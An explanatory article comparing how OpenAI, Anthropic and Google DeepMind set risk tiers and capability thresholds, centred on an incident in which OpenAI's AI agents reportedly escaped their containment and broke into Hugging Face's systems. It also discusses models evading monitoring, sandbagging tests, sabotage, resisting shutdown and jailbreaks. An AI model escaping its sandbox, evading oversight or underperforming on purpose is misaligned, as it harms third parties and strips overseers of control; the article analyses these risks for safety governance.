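# How frontier AI developers assign risk tiers: thresholds, evidence and security incidents

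## What a risk tier is and what it sets in motion

During an OpenAI hacking test in July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Outsiders asked whether OpenAI had to classify the models behind those agents as "Critical", the top risk tier in its safety framework.

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer of frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. A risk tier is a level in such a policy. When a developer assigns a model to a tier, it must then take the measures that tier requires, which range from protecting the model more tightly to halting its development. OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible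 Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes its levels as having an "if-then" structure, in which set precautions follow if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities.

Whether a model meets the condition for a risk tier depends on what it can do. A break-in by a model may be strong or weak evidence of that ability, depending on how well the target was defended and how much help the agents had.

### How bad the harm has to be

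These policies cover a narrow range of AI harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose thresholds the company was still applying in September 2026, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic (2023) used nearly the same figures in the first version of its policy, but added that an AI model must directly cause the damage and that the damage would not have happened otherwise. Most fraud and cybercrime fall far below that level, and OpenAI leaves them to other parts of its safety work. A break-in at one company would normally fall below it too. The tier therefore depends on whether the ability involved in the Hugging Face incident could lead to harm on the larger scale, rather than on how much damage the incident did.

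The definition also determines which capabilities get tiers. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the route to severe harm is plausible and measurable, the harm is "net new" (nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021), and the harm is immediate or irreversible. The three areas that meet these criteria are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

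OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law and which uses a much lower harm bar. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. For cyber-attacks and biological weapons, its upper two tiers repeat the wording of High and Critical almost word for word, even though the dollar figure is lower by a factor of a hundred or more. This suggests that the harm figure has little effect on where a capability threshold is set.

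### From threat model to decision

Biological weapons make a good worked example, because OpenAI has spelled out most of the steps for them.

The company starts with a threat model, a causal path from a capability, through some actor, to a severe harm. Here the actor is a novice, someone with basic technical training in a relevant field but no real expertise. An AI model gives this person enough help to make a known biological weapon that they could not have made before, so attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups become more likely and more frequent. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves the threat model.

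OpenAI then turns the story into a capability threshold, a description of what a model must be able to do to enter the tier. For High in biology, the model must give novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. Critical is based on a different story, in which a model helps an expert create a new and highly dangerous agent, or carries out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI's general rule is that High capability strengthens existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability opens a route with no precedent.

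OpenAI uses proxies to test for the biological threshold, because a direct test would mean watching novices build a weapon. In its capability evaluations, it asks the model for sensitive information across five stages of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some questions are about how to fix failed laboratory procedures. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use tools, for example to order precursor materials online. Most of these tests run automatically, and OpenAI decides in advance which results would indicate that a model may have reached the threshold. For more certainty, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

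The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software they have. This process, known as elicitation, is meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better technique.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group weighs the scores along with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were, so no score by itself puts a model in a tier. The group then finds that the model has crossed the threshold, that the model has not crossed it, or that the group needs more evidence.

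If the group finds that the model has reached High in biology, OpenAI must protect it against theft, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to outsiders. For each plausible way a release could lead to the harm, staff pick a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a level it has to reach. They might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run automatic monitors that block them, or restrict the biological capabilities to vetted researchers. To check the refusals, they might pay people to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse. All of this goes into a second document, the Safeguards Report. A Critical model needs safeguards earlier, during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

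Finally, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. It can recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides.

In practice the steps overlap, so a tier can change what a company does before any model is in it. OpenAI has committed to starting work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It did so in June 2025, when its models were approaching High in biology. According to its August 2026 account, it set out steps then to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, bring in external experts and add security controls.

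### Capability and residual risk

Developers measure two separate things in this chain. They assign the tier based on what the model can do without its safeguards, and decide whether to release it based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains when the safeguards are working.

Anthropic set a model's level by its underlying knowledge and ability, which meant classifying the model in a state customers never use. It gave its reasons in 2023. A thief might steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can train the refusals away, almost certainly for less than 1% of the cost of the original training. The model also exists inside the company before it has had any safety training. Anthropic therefore separated the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, such as theft or escape during internal use, from the risks of letting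 people use it. Refusal training helps against a customer with a dangerous request but does very little against a thief. For release, Anthropic required a different test, in which experts attack the model with its safety training and misuse detection switched on.

OpenAI at first gave each model two scores. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff ran the same evaluations on a version of the model without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and a version with them. OpenAI had to strengthen its protection of a model's weights if the model scored "high" before safeguards, even if it scored "medium" after them. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

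In 2025 OpenAI dropped the second score, calling it "flawed" to re-run capability evaluations on the safeguarded model. It did not elaborate much, but a model that declines every test question scores low even if a simple jailbreak would get it to answer them all. The test also doesn't measure safeguards outside the model, such as account bans. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately.

Since that change, good safeguards cannot lower a model's tier and only affect what the developer may do with the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) could therefore rate the company's new model, Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity and still judge it fit for release, on the ground that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The tier depends on Astra's ability to carry out attacks, and OpenAI supported it with working attacks that Astra had built against a hardened browser and operating system.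 Its evidence for the safeguards, which has no bearing on that ability, included Astra's refusal of 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

It also does not show by itself that the remaining risk is acceptable, since 8.5% of the requests got through and much depends on what the monitors behind the model catch. This part of the system is less precise than the capability part, which has written thresholds, however flawed. No published number defines "sufficiently". The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the types of misuse safeguard that OpenAI listed in 2025 but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI also considers what rival models already make possible and how well their developers guard them, so the same model with the same safeguards might pass in one year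 and fail in another. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise makes an explicit, separate judgement about whether a risk is acceptable, alongside its analysis of what a model can do.

### Where the tiers came from

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, first suggested policies of this kind, and in September 2023 Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish one. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous capability, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but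 promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic acknowledged a limit to its analogy with biosafety levels. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels cover systems that nobody has built, so the company would be "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic meant "ASL-3" to specify precautions, as a biosafety level does, and used "ASL-3 model" as shorthand for a model that needs those precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defined ASL Standards more formally, as sets of technical and operational measures. OpenAI's High and Critical, by contrast, are labels for capability.

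OpenAI followed in December 2023 with four levels (low, medium, high and critical) in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It wanted the gradations so it could get ahead of escalating threats. In April 2025 it cut the levels to two, High and Critical, explaining that the lower two "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". That seems mostly fair, since no duty had depended on a model moving from low to medium, and "medium" had mattered only as the highest level at which a model could be released.

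The cut did remove a public signal, though, because the newer classifications show that a model is below High but not how far below. Axios noted in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that recent models had already risen to "medium" in persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in the same revision because it did not fit the definition of severe harm.

Developers have since continued to change their tiers. Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in April 2026, adding a new kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework again.

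### Three meanings of "security"

The word "security" stands for three different things in these documents, and the Hugging Face case involves all of them.

Developers test a model's cyber capability, which is how well it finds flaws in software, writes code to exploit them and carries out an attack. OpenAI assigns risk tiers in this area, among others. Defenders can also use this capability.

A risk tier requires the developer to protect the model's weights and the company's internal systems with security controls such as restricted access, multi-factor authentication and outside audits. These controls can apply regardless of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI, for example, must guard a model against theft if it reaches High in biology. In 2023, Anthropic's aim for ASL-3 was to make criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights, and to ensure that states could do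 so only at significant expense.

A security incident is an event in which a person or a model actually got into a system or out of one. OpenAI's governance framework covers incidents, protection of model weights and cyber tiers in three separate parts, but it lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for the company's risk assessments, so an incident can influence a classification.

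In the Hugging Face incident, agents with considerable cyber capability got past the controls meant to contain them and caused an incident at another company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, treated this and the early evidence about Astra as separate developments. Astra took no part in the break-in, but the risks are harder to separate. OpenAI's 2025 framework had warned that a model able to act on its own for long stretches, and to bypass sandboxing (the isolation of a model from outside systems) or monitoring, could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. An escape therefore bears on the cyber tier and also on any safeguard, in biology or elsewhere, that assumes the sandbox will hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that, because of the incident, the company would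 no longer rely on sandboxing alone to contain its most capable models and would train them with no live access to the internet.

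## How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind can place a model in a risk tier if it is good enough at hacking. Hacking ability doesn't directly determine a model's tier at Anthropic, because the thresholds in its current policy cover weapons, sabotage and automated research but not cyber-attacks. A model's tier therefore depends partly on who built it and when, since developers revise these documents often.

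### The documents in force

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025, though much of its content dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical tier, but on 1 September 2026 it put Astra in that tier under the 2025 threshold. OpenAI (2026) published the newer Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

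Anthropic is on version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the fourth revision since a rewrite in February. The policy is no longer organized around AI Safety Levels. It lists four thresholds and, for each, the measures Anthropic plans to take itself and those it thinks every frontier developer should take. The industry-wide measures are more ambitious, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them, or to pause, if its competitors don't. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead. It concedes that developers may differ a lot on what counts as a good argument. Version 3.4 also defines catastrophic risk in words, with existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples,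 rather than in deaths and dollars as the 2023 policy did.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions in under two years. To set its main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to follow one. The Tracked Capability Levels, added in April, are lower and cover "significant" rather than severe risks. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

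Other developers have written down less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit METR, compares 12 companies' policies element by element. All 12 include provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. Eight set conditions for halting development and seven address eliciting a model's full capabilities, with Meta's doing both. Nine cover how often to run evaluations. xAI's policy does none of these three things. These counts are useful for spotting gaps, but they treat vague provisions the same as precise ones.

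The table paraphrases the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's entry for loss of control comes from its governance framework, because the Preparedness Framework has no tier of that name.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the engineering of a threat without a human | Non-novel weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy a weapon of catastrophic potential. Novel weapons: replaces a world-leading specialist in developing a new one | Tracked and Critical levels for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |
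| Cyber | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. Critical: exploits unknown flaws across many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold | Critical level for help with preparing or carrying out cyber-attacks |
| AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Replaces the whole research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Critical levels for research ability that could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks |
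| Loss of control | Tier 2: does expert-level work and reliably evades detection. Tier 3: outperforms the best experts, and monitoring cannot rule out evasion | Holds enough trust, access, autonomy and guile to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |

Anthropic abbreviates its two weapons thresholds elsewhere as CB-1 (non-novel) and CB-2 (novel).

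### Helping a novice, helping an expert

OpenAI's High tier in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 both depend on how much a model helps someone with little training. Help counts only if the person could not have got it otherwise, so the developer needs a baseline. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the previous year's, a series of small improvements could eventually enable novices to make a weapon without any one model adding a "meaningful" amount of help.

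In principle, this criterion is among the easier ones to test, because evaluators can run a controlled trial. They give one group of novices the model and another group only the older tools, then compare how far each gets. But they can't let anyone carry out the dangerous steps, so they substitute harmless tasks and guess how well success on those carries over. The control group also gets harder to arrange every year, because evaluators can't give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021. Neither company defines "meaningful" or "significantly" with a number, so people can still dispute whether a clear result meets the threshold.

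Anthropic's threshold looks harder to reach in one respect. It requires a novice to obtain and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, while OpenAI's requires a novice only to create a known threat.

For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs but none of the world's few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of such a specialist at every stage, from designing a new agent to releasing it. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's Critical tier instead describes a model that helps someone who is already an expert.

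The two companies also measure severity differently. OpenAI refers to agents on the US CDC's Class A list, while Anthropic looks for consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthrax is on the CDC list but rarely spreads between people, so a new agent like it would arguably meet OpenAI's severity criterion but not Anthropic's.

Help to experts is much harder to test. Few people have the relevant expertise to take part in a trial. Evaluators also have to separate what the model contributed from what the expert already knew, whereas when a novice succeeds they know roughly where the knowledge came from. There is no answer key for a new agent, so graders must judge whether a design would work without anyone making it.

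### Acting without a human

Some thresholds concern what a model can do without human help. OpenAI's Critical tiers in biology and cybersecurity both include a version in which the model completes the whole task by itself. Evaluators can test for this by giving a model tools and a goal. A success is strong evidence of the capability, at least in that environment, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not elicit the model's full ability. Cyber capabilities are easier to test because evaluators can build practice networks and run copies of real software. To test the biological version directly, they would have to connect the model to laboratory equipment and let it work towards a dangerous pathogen.

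Thresholds for loss of control are harder to word because the risk depends on more than what a model can do. Anthropic heads its column "Capability or usage threshold", and its sabotage threshold depends on how heavily people rely on a model and how much access it has to sensitive assets. An unchanged model could cross that threshold if Anthropic gave it more permissions. Google DeepMind also considers propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. Google DeepMind can accept the risk from a model at the Tracked level for misalignment if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that the harm would require.

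One of OpenAI's criteria for its top loss-of-control tier is that monitoring a model's actions and written reasoning cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion. Testers who find no evasion therefore cannot tell whether the model is harmless or very good at evading. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement. In the Preparedness Framework, it treats sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests, as a research subject. It proposes finding a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or, failing that, assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

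*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that cybersecurity is the only category in the framework that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs these safeguards before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. The entries for High in biology and self-improvement have no such requirement.

### Speeding up AI research

OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

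Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways as well. Either its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times a competitive cost, or the company sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

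The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the change, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Developers already hold most of the evidence for this kind of criterion in the record of their own progress. Google DeepMind points out that an attacker may put much more effort into drawing out a model's biological or cyber abilities than the developer's testers did, but that outsiders are unlikely to outspend a frontier company on AI research. It therefore allows itself to use its own rate of progress as evidence, in addition to evaluations.

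The main drawback of a threshold based on a sustained speed-up is that the evidence arrives late. By the time a company has sustained a fivefold speed-up for several months, it has already built several generations of models under the conditions the threshold was meant to detect. It is also hard to establish that AI caused the speed-up, because nobody can rerun the year without the AI. Outsiders would struggle to check either the speed-up or its cause, since they see release dates but not the pace of work inside the company.

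### The same model under two frameworks

Suppose a developer has a model that cuts the time needed for a generation of progress from 20 weeks to 8, and this pace holds for half a year. Every researcher uses the model as a very good assistant, but it cannot replace the research staff and is not a superhuman scientist. Suppose also that 20 weeks is the developer's fastest pace without AI help, that staff and computing power have barely changed, and that the acceleration seems likely to continue.

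Progress is now running at 2.5 times the old rate. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is 2 times, so the model meets it. Anthropic would then plan for measures including ambitious security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, and logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble.

OpenAI's threshold for Critical is a fivefold speedup, so a generation would have to take four weeks. The model would be at High, where the only listed requirement for self-improvement is security controls that meet the High standard. The companies could agree on every measurement here and still rate the model differently. The difference is large because, at Critical, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

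If the same model could also break into reasonably hardened networks by itself, OpenAI would rate it High in cyber as well and would need safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Anthropic might well take precautions too, but it has no cyber threshold that would trigger them.

### Uniquely enabling a named harm

Meta's 2025 framework started by naming specific catastrophic harms, then classified a model by whether it would uniquely enable someone to cause one. A model with an impressive but harmless skill would therefore not cross a threshold because of that skill.

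The word "uniquely" is hard to apply, though, because evaluators have to consider every other way of reaching the same outcome, including rival models and ordinary software. If a competitor releases an equally capable model, the first model may no longer be unique, although it is as dangerous as before. Evaluators also can't test the full outcome, because it would be a catastrophe, so they have to break the path to it into steps and test those. A model that fails one step might then seem safe even if a moderately skilled person could complete that step for it.

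### OpenAI's five tests, and persuasion

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Measurable" means that OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed these five criteria.

Requiring that a risk be measurable can exclude a widely recognized danger. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked group, explaining that much of the necessary information is classified and that it could not fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers such as the need for fissile material. These weapons became a Research Category, an area in which OpenAI works on threat models and evaluations but has no tiers. A model's ability to survive, copy itself and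 resist shutdown is also a Research Category, because OpenAI judged the threat models too immature. A capability may be untracked because nobody yet knows how to measure it, so its absence from the tiers is weak evidence of safety, even if leaving it out is a sensible use of testers' time.

OpenAI dropped persuasion altogether, without identifying which of the five tests it failed. The company argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content, and that it already bans using its products to manipulate political views. Persuasion probably fits the last two tests least well, since propaganda long predates 2021 and most shifts in opinion build slowly and can reverse.

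Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". His objection rests on the framework's first version, in which Critical persuasion meant the ability to produce content that could move almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, and High meant roughly the skill of someone who can change a whole country. Mowshowitz argued that no response by society could cope with the Critical level, even with advance warning, though he accepted that others could handle the "medium" risks. He also ran OpenAI's reasoning past o3, one of the company's own models. Its output described the reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

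His argument seems stronger than OpenAI's for the upper levels. A model with Critical persuasion would be new by any standard, and OpenAI writes Critical thresholds for biology precisely to watch for abilities that no model has yet. OpenAI's case is stronger for the models it had in 2025, which had reached only "medium".

OpenAI's governance framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no tiers for it. The company says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess these risks, and that monitoring after release may suit them better than testing before release. Google DeepMind has a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, so a very persuasive model could reach a threshold at Google DeepMind without reaching one at OpenAI.

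### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Almost all of these thresholds describe what a model can do. A developer could instead limit risk itself, for instance by capping the number of expected deaths per year that a release may add. The argument for this is that risk is what everyone cares about, and it depends not only on capability but also on how many people would try to misuse the model and the state of the defences they would face.

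A developer could set its threshold as a limit on the expected deaths a model adds each year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI help, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. A model that raises each group's chance to 1 in 200 raises the toll to 500, so it adds 400. A developer with a limit of 100 added deaths a year would have to hold the model back or add safeguards. It could use the same limit for cyber-attacks and compare the two risks.

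But the figure of ten groups is a guess. If the true number is one, the model adds 40 deaths a year and passes. If it is a hundred, the model adds 4,000. The model's ability, which evaluators can test at least roughly, is the same in both cases. A developer keen to release could also choose a low guess, and no one could show that it was wrong. Such a guess seems too weak a basis for a binding rule at present. Risk analysis can still help to decide where to set a capability threshold, much as Google DeepMind works backwards from a path to harm.

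Existing frameworks contain parts of a risk threshold but not the numbers. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, but it words its tiers as capabilities and gives no maximum probability. Anthropic comes closer to a risk threshold. At CB-1 it recommends that a developer argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This limits the added risk but gives no figure. When Google DeepMind decides whether to accept the risk from a model that people could misuse, it considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

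### How tightly to guard the weights

The frameworks also attach security requirements to thresholds, and the wording of these requirements varies at least as much. OpenAI has one security standard, for High, which applies in all three of its domains. It lists practices, including access limits, audits and a team that watches for intrusions around the clock, but OpenAI does not specify which attackers these practices have to stop.

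Anthropic's security recommendations to the industry describe the attackers developers should guard against. At CB-1, these are opportunistic thieves. At CB-2 and at its threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, the second-highest of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. For automated research, Anthropic also recommends controls that stop insiders, including the developer's own chief executive, from getting around the rules on internal use. Anthropic's plan for itself at CB-2 is protection at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, across a wider set of uses.

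Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each Critical Capability Level, and the outside analysis of version 3.1 describes its heightened "Security Level 2+" standard as an improvement. But Google DeepMind can accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. If every developer judged its security by comparison with its rivals, all of them could be equally vulnerable to theft.

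A list of practices is easier to audit than a claim to withstand a class of attacker. An auditor can establish in an afternoon whether staff use multi-factor authentication, while testing whether a company could keep out a major state's hackers takes expensive mock attacks and considerable judgement. But a company can follow every practice on a list and still have its weights stolen by a skilled enough attacker. For Critical models, OpenAI's 2025 framework only instructs the company to halt further development until it has specified a standard, without listing practices or naming a class of attacker.

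## OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds, clause by clause

OpenAI applied the same April 2025 wording of its cyber thresholds to three models in 2026. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in February, rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High a few months later, and put Astra at Critical in September. Each threshold is one sentence long, and OpenAI did not define most of the words that would decide a close case.

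### What High requires

A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The usual bottleneck is a shortage of skilled people. A criminal group may have only a few members who can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and each can handle only so many targets. OpenAI lists two ways a model might remove the bottleneck. It could automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws, which presumably means flaws useful in a real attack.

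OpenAI joined these clauses with an "or", so a model should need to meet only one, but in practice the company asks for more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had taken three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It has a benchmark for each skill and treats excellent results on all three as necessary for High but not sufficient. GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below High because it was not consistent enough. So a model that was excellent at finding and exploiting flaws but unreliable over a long operation could meet the published threshold and still not be rated High.

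The working version has a sensible rationale, since an attacker whose tools keep failing is easier to catch. But someone who read only the framework would expect OpenAI to raise the tier earlier than it does.

The word "automating" also makes the threshold harder to meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and points out that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates anything. If a model helps a gang attack ten times as many companies, the model has removed the gang's bottleneck, even if people still make the decisions. The opening words of the threshold seem to cover this case, and OpenAI introduced its two examples with "including", but both are about automation.

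It is also unclear how much defence makes a target "reasonably hardened". OpenAI conceded that its practice networks did not yet represent hardened targets, because they lacked the defences and monitoring that could disrupt an attack in progress. Partly for this reason, OpenAI could not be certain that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, so it applied the tier as a precaution.

### Two ways to reach Critical

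A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, with tools, can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and do so "without human intervention". The second is that the model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened ..." when given only a high-level goal.

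Security teams grade flaws by how much damage an attacker could do with them, so by "all severity levels" OpenAI probably meant that a Critical model must be able to exploit even the most severe flaws. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude a model that could exploit only the most severe flaws and none of the trivial ones, which can't be what OpenAI meant. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, raised the problem in an interview for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). He thought a model might have to show something like access to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the rest of the machine. On that view, a model could break into many systems but stay at High if it gained only an ordinary user's permissions.

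OpenAI attached no number to "many", though the word clearly refers to systems, not flaws. The main evidence OpenAI published for Astra came from one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. OpenAI may have reasoned that a model able to break two of the best-defended kinds of software could break plenty of others. That is a fair inference, but it makes "many" a prediction about what the model could do elsewhere. The figures for a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, also leave open whether it could break many systems. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported OpenAI's claim that the model helped to develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws, all of them in one system, the Linux kernel.

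"Hardened" seems to have two senses. A hardened browser has built-in protections such as a sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after exploiting a first flaw. A hardened company network also has people and software watching it who can remove an intruder. OpenAI had the second sense in mind when it described the shortcomings of its practice networks. A model can break a hardened browser in a laboratory with no one defending it, so success there is fairly weak evidence that it could get through a defended network unnoticed.

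The best guide to what OpenAI means by "critical systems" is its description of the harm, which mentions military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure. A web browser is none of these, but OpenAI accepted one as evidence, so it seems to have read "critical" as covering software that much else depends on. That reading is defensible, since the people who run power stations also use browsers.

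OpenAI's harm description also bears on the meaning of "novel", because it gives "novel zero-days" and new methods of command-and-control (the channel through which an attacker directs machines they have taken over) as examples of novel operations. If one new zero-day is enough to make an attack novel, the novel-attack condition is much easier to meet than the other condition. A model would need to break into a hardened target from a general instruction, using a flaw it had discovered, but would not have to do so in many systems or at every level of severity. However, spies and criminals have used zero-days for decades, and OpenAI's general definition of Critical refers to a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". This favours a narrower reading, in which the plan of attack itself must be new to defenders. "Novel zero-days" could fit this reading too, because every zero-day is unknown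 to defenders and the adjective would otherwise add nothing. This is probably the most important ambiguity in the threshold, since it affects whether a single intrusion could be enough to meet it.

Neither condition specifies a success rate, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts "can" do the task. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry in private, but it is much less useful against a network whose defenders notice the failed attempts.

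When OpenAI announced Astra's classification, it repeated both conditions almost word for word, but it also explained the tier in plainer language, saying Astra could discover unknown flaws and build exploits for them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This version leaves out the severity levels and the word "critical", and it allows more human help, since a person could guide some of the steps. Astra may well meet the stricter wording too, but a weaker model's tier could depend on which version is applied.

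### Four imagined models

The first imagined model finds one zero-day in a minor service, such as a little-used file converter, and writes a working exploit for it. This falls well short of the zero-day condition because the service is a single, poorly defended system that hardly anyone depends on. One lucky find also doesn't remove a bottleneck, so the model might not even reach High.

Real models have done much more than this without reaching Critical. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, reported that Sol had discovered multiple zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. It also reported that success rates remained low and that the earlier GPT-5.5 had found the most severe of the flaws too. OpenAI rated Sol as High. The flaw in the minor service would matter more if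 the model used it as one step in a longer break-in to reach something valuable behind that service. Whether the model then met the novel-attack condition would depend on how hardened the final target was and which reading of "novel" is correct.

Suppose a model breaks two browsers but no operating system. In a typical browser attack, one flaw lets the attacker run code inside the browser's sandbox, a second lets that code escape onto the computer, and a third, in the operating system, gives full control of the machine. This model can complete the first two stages but not the third.

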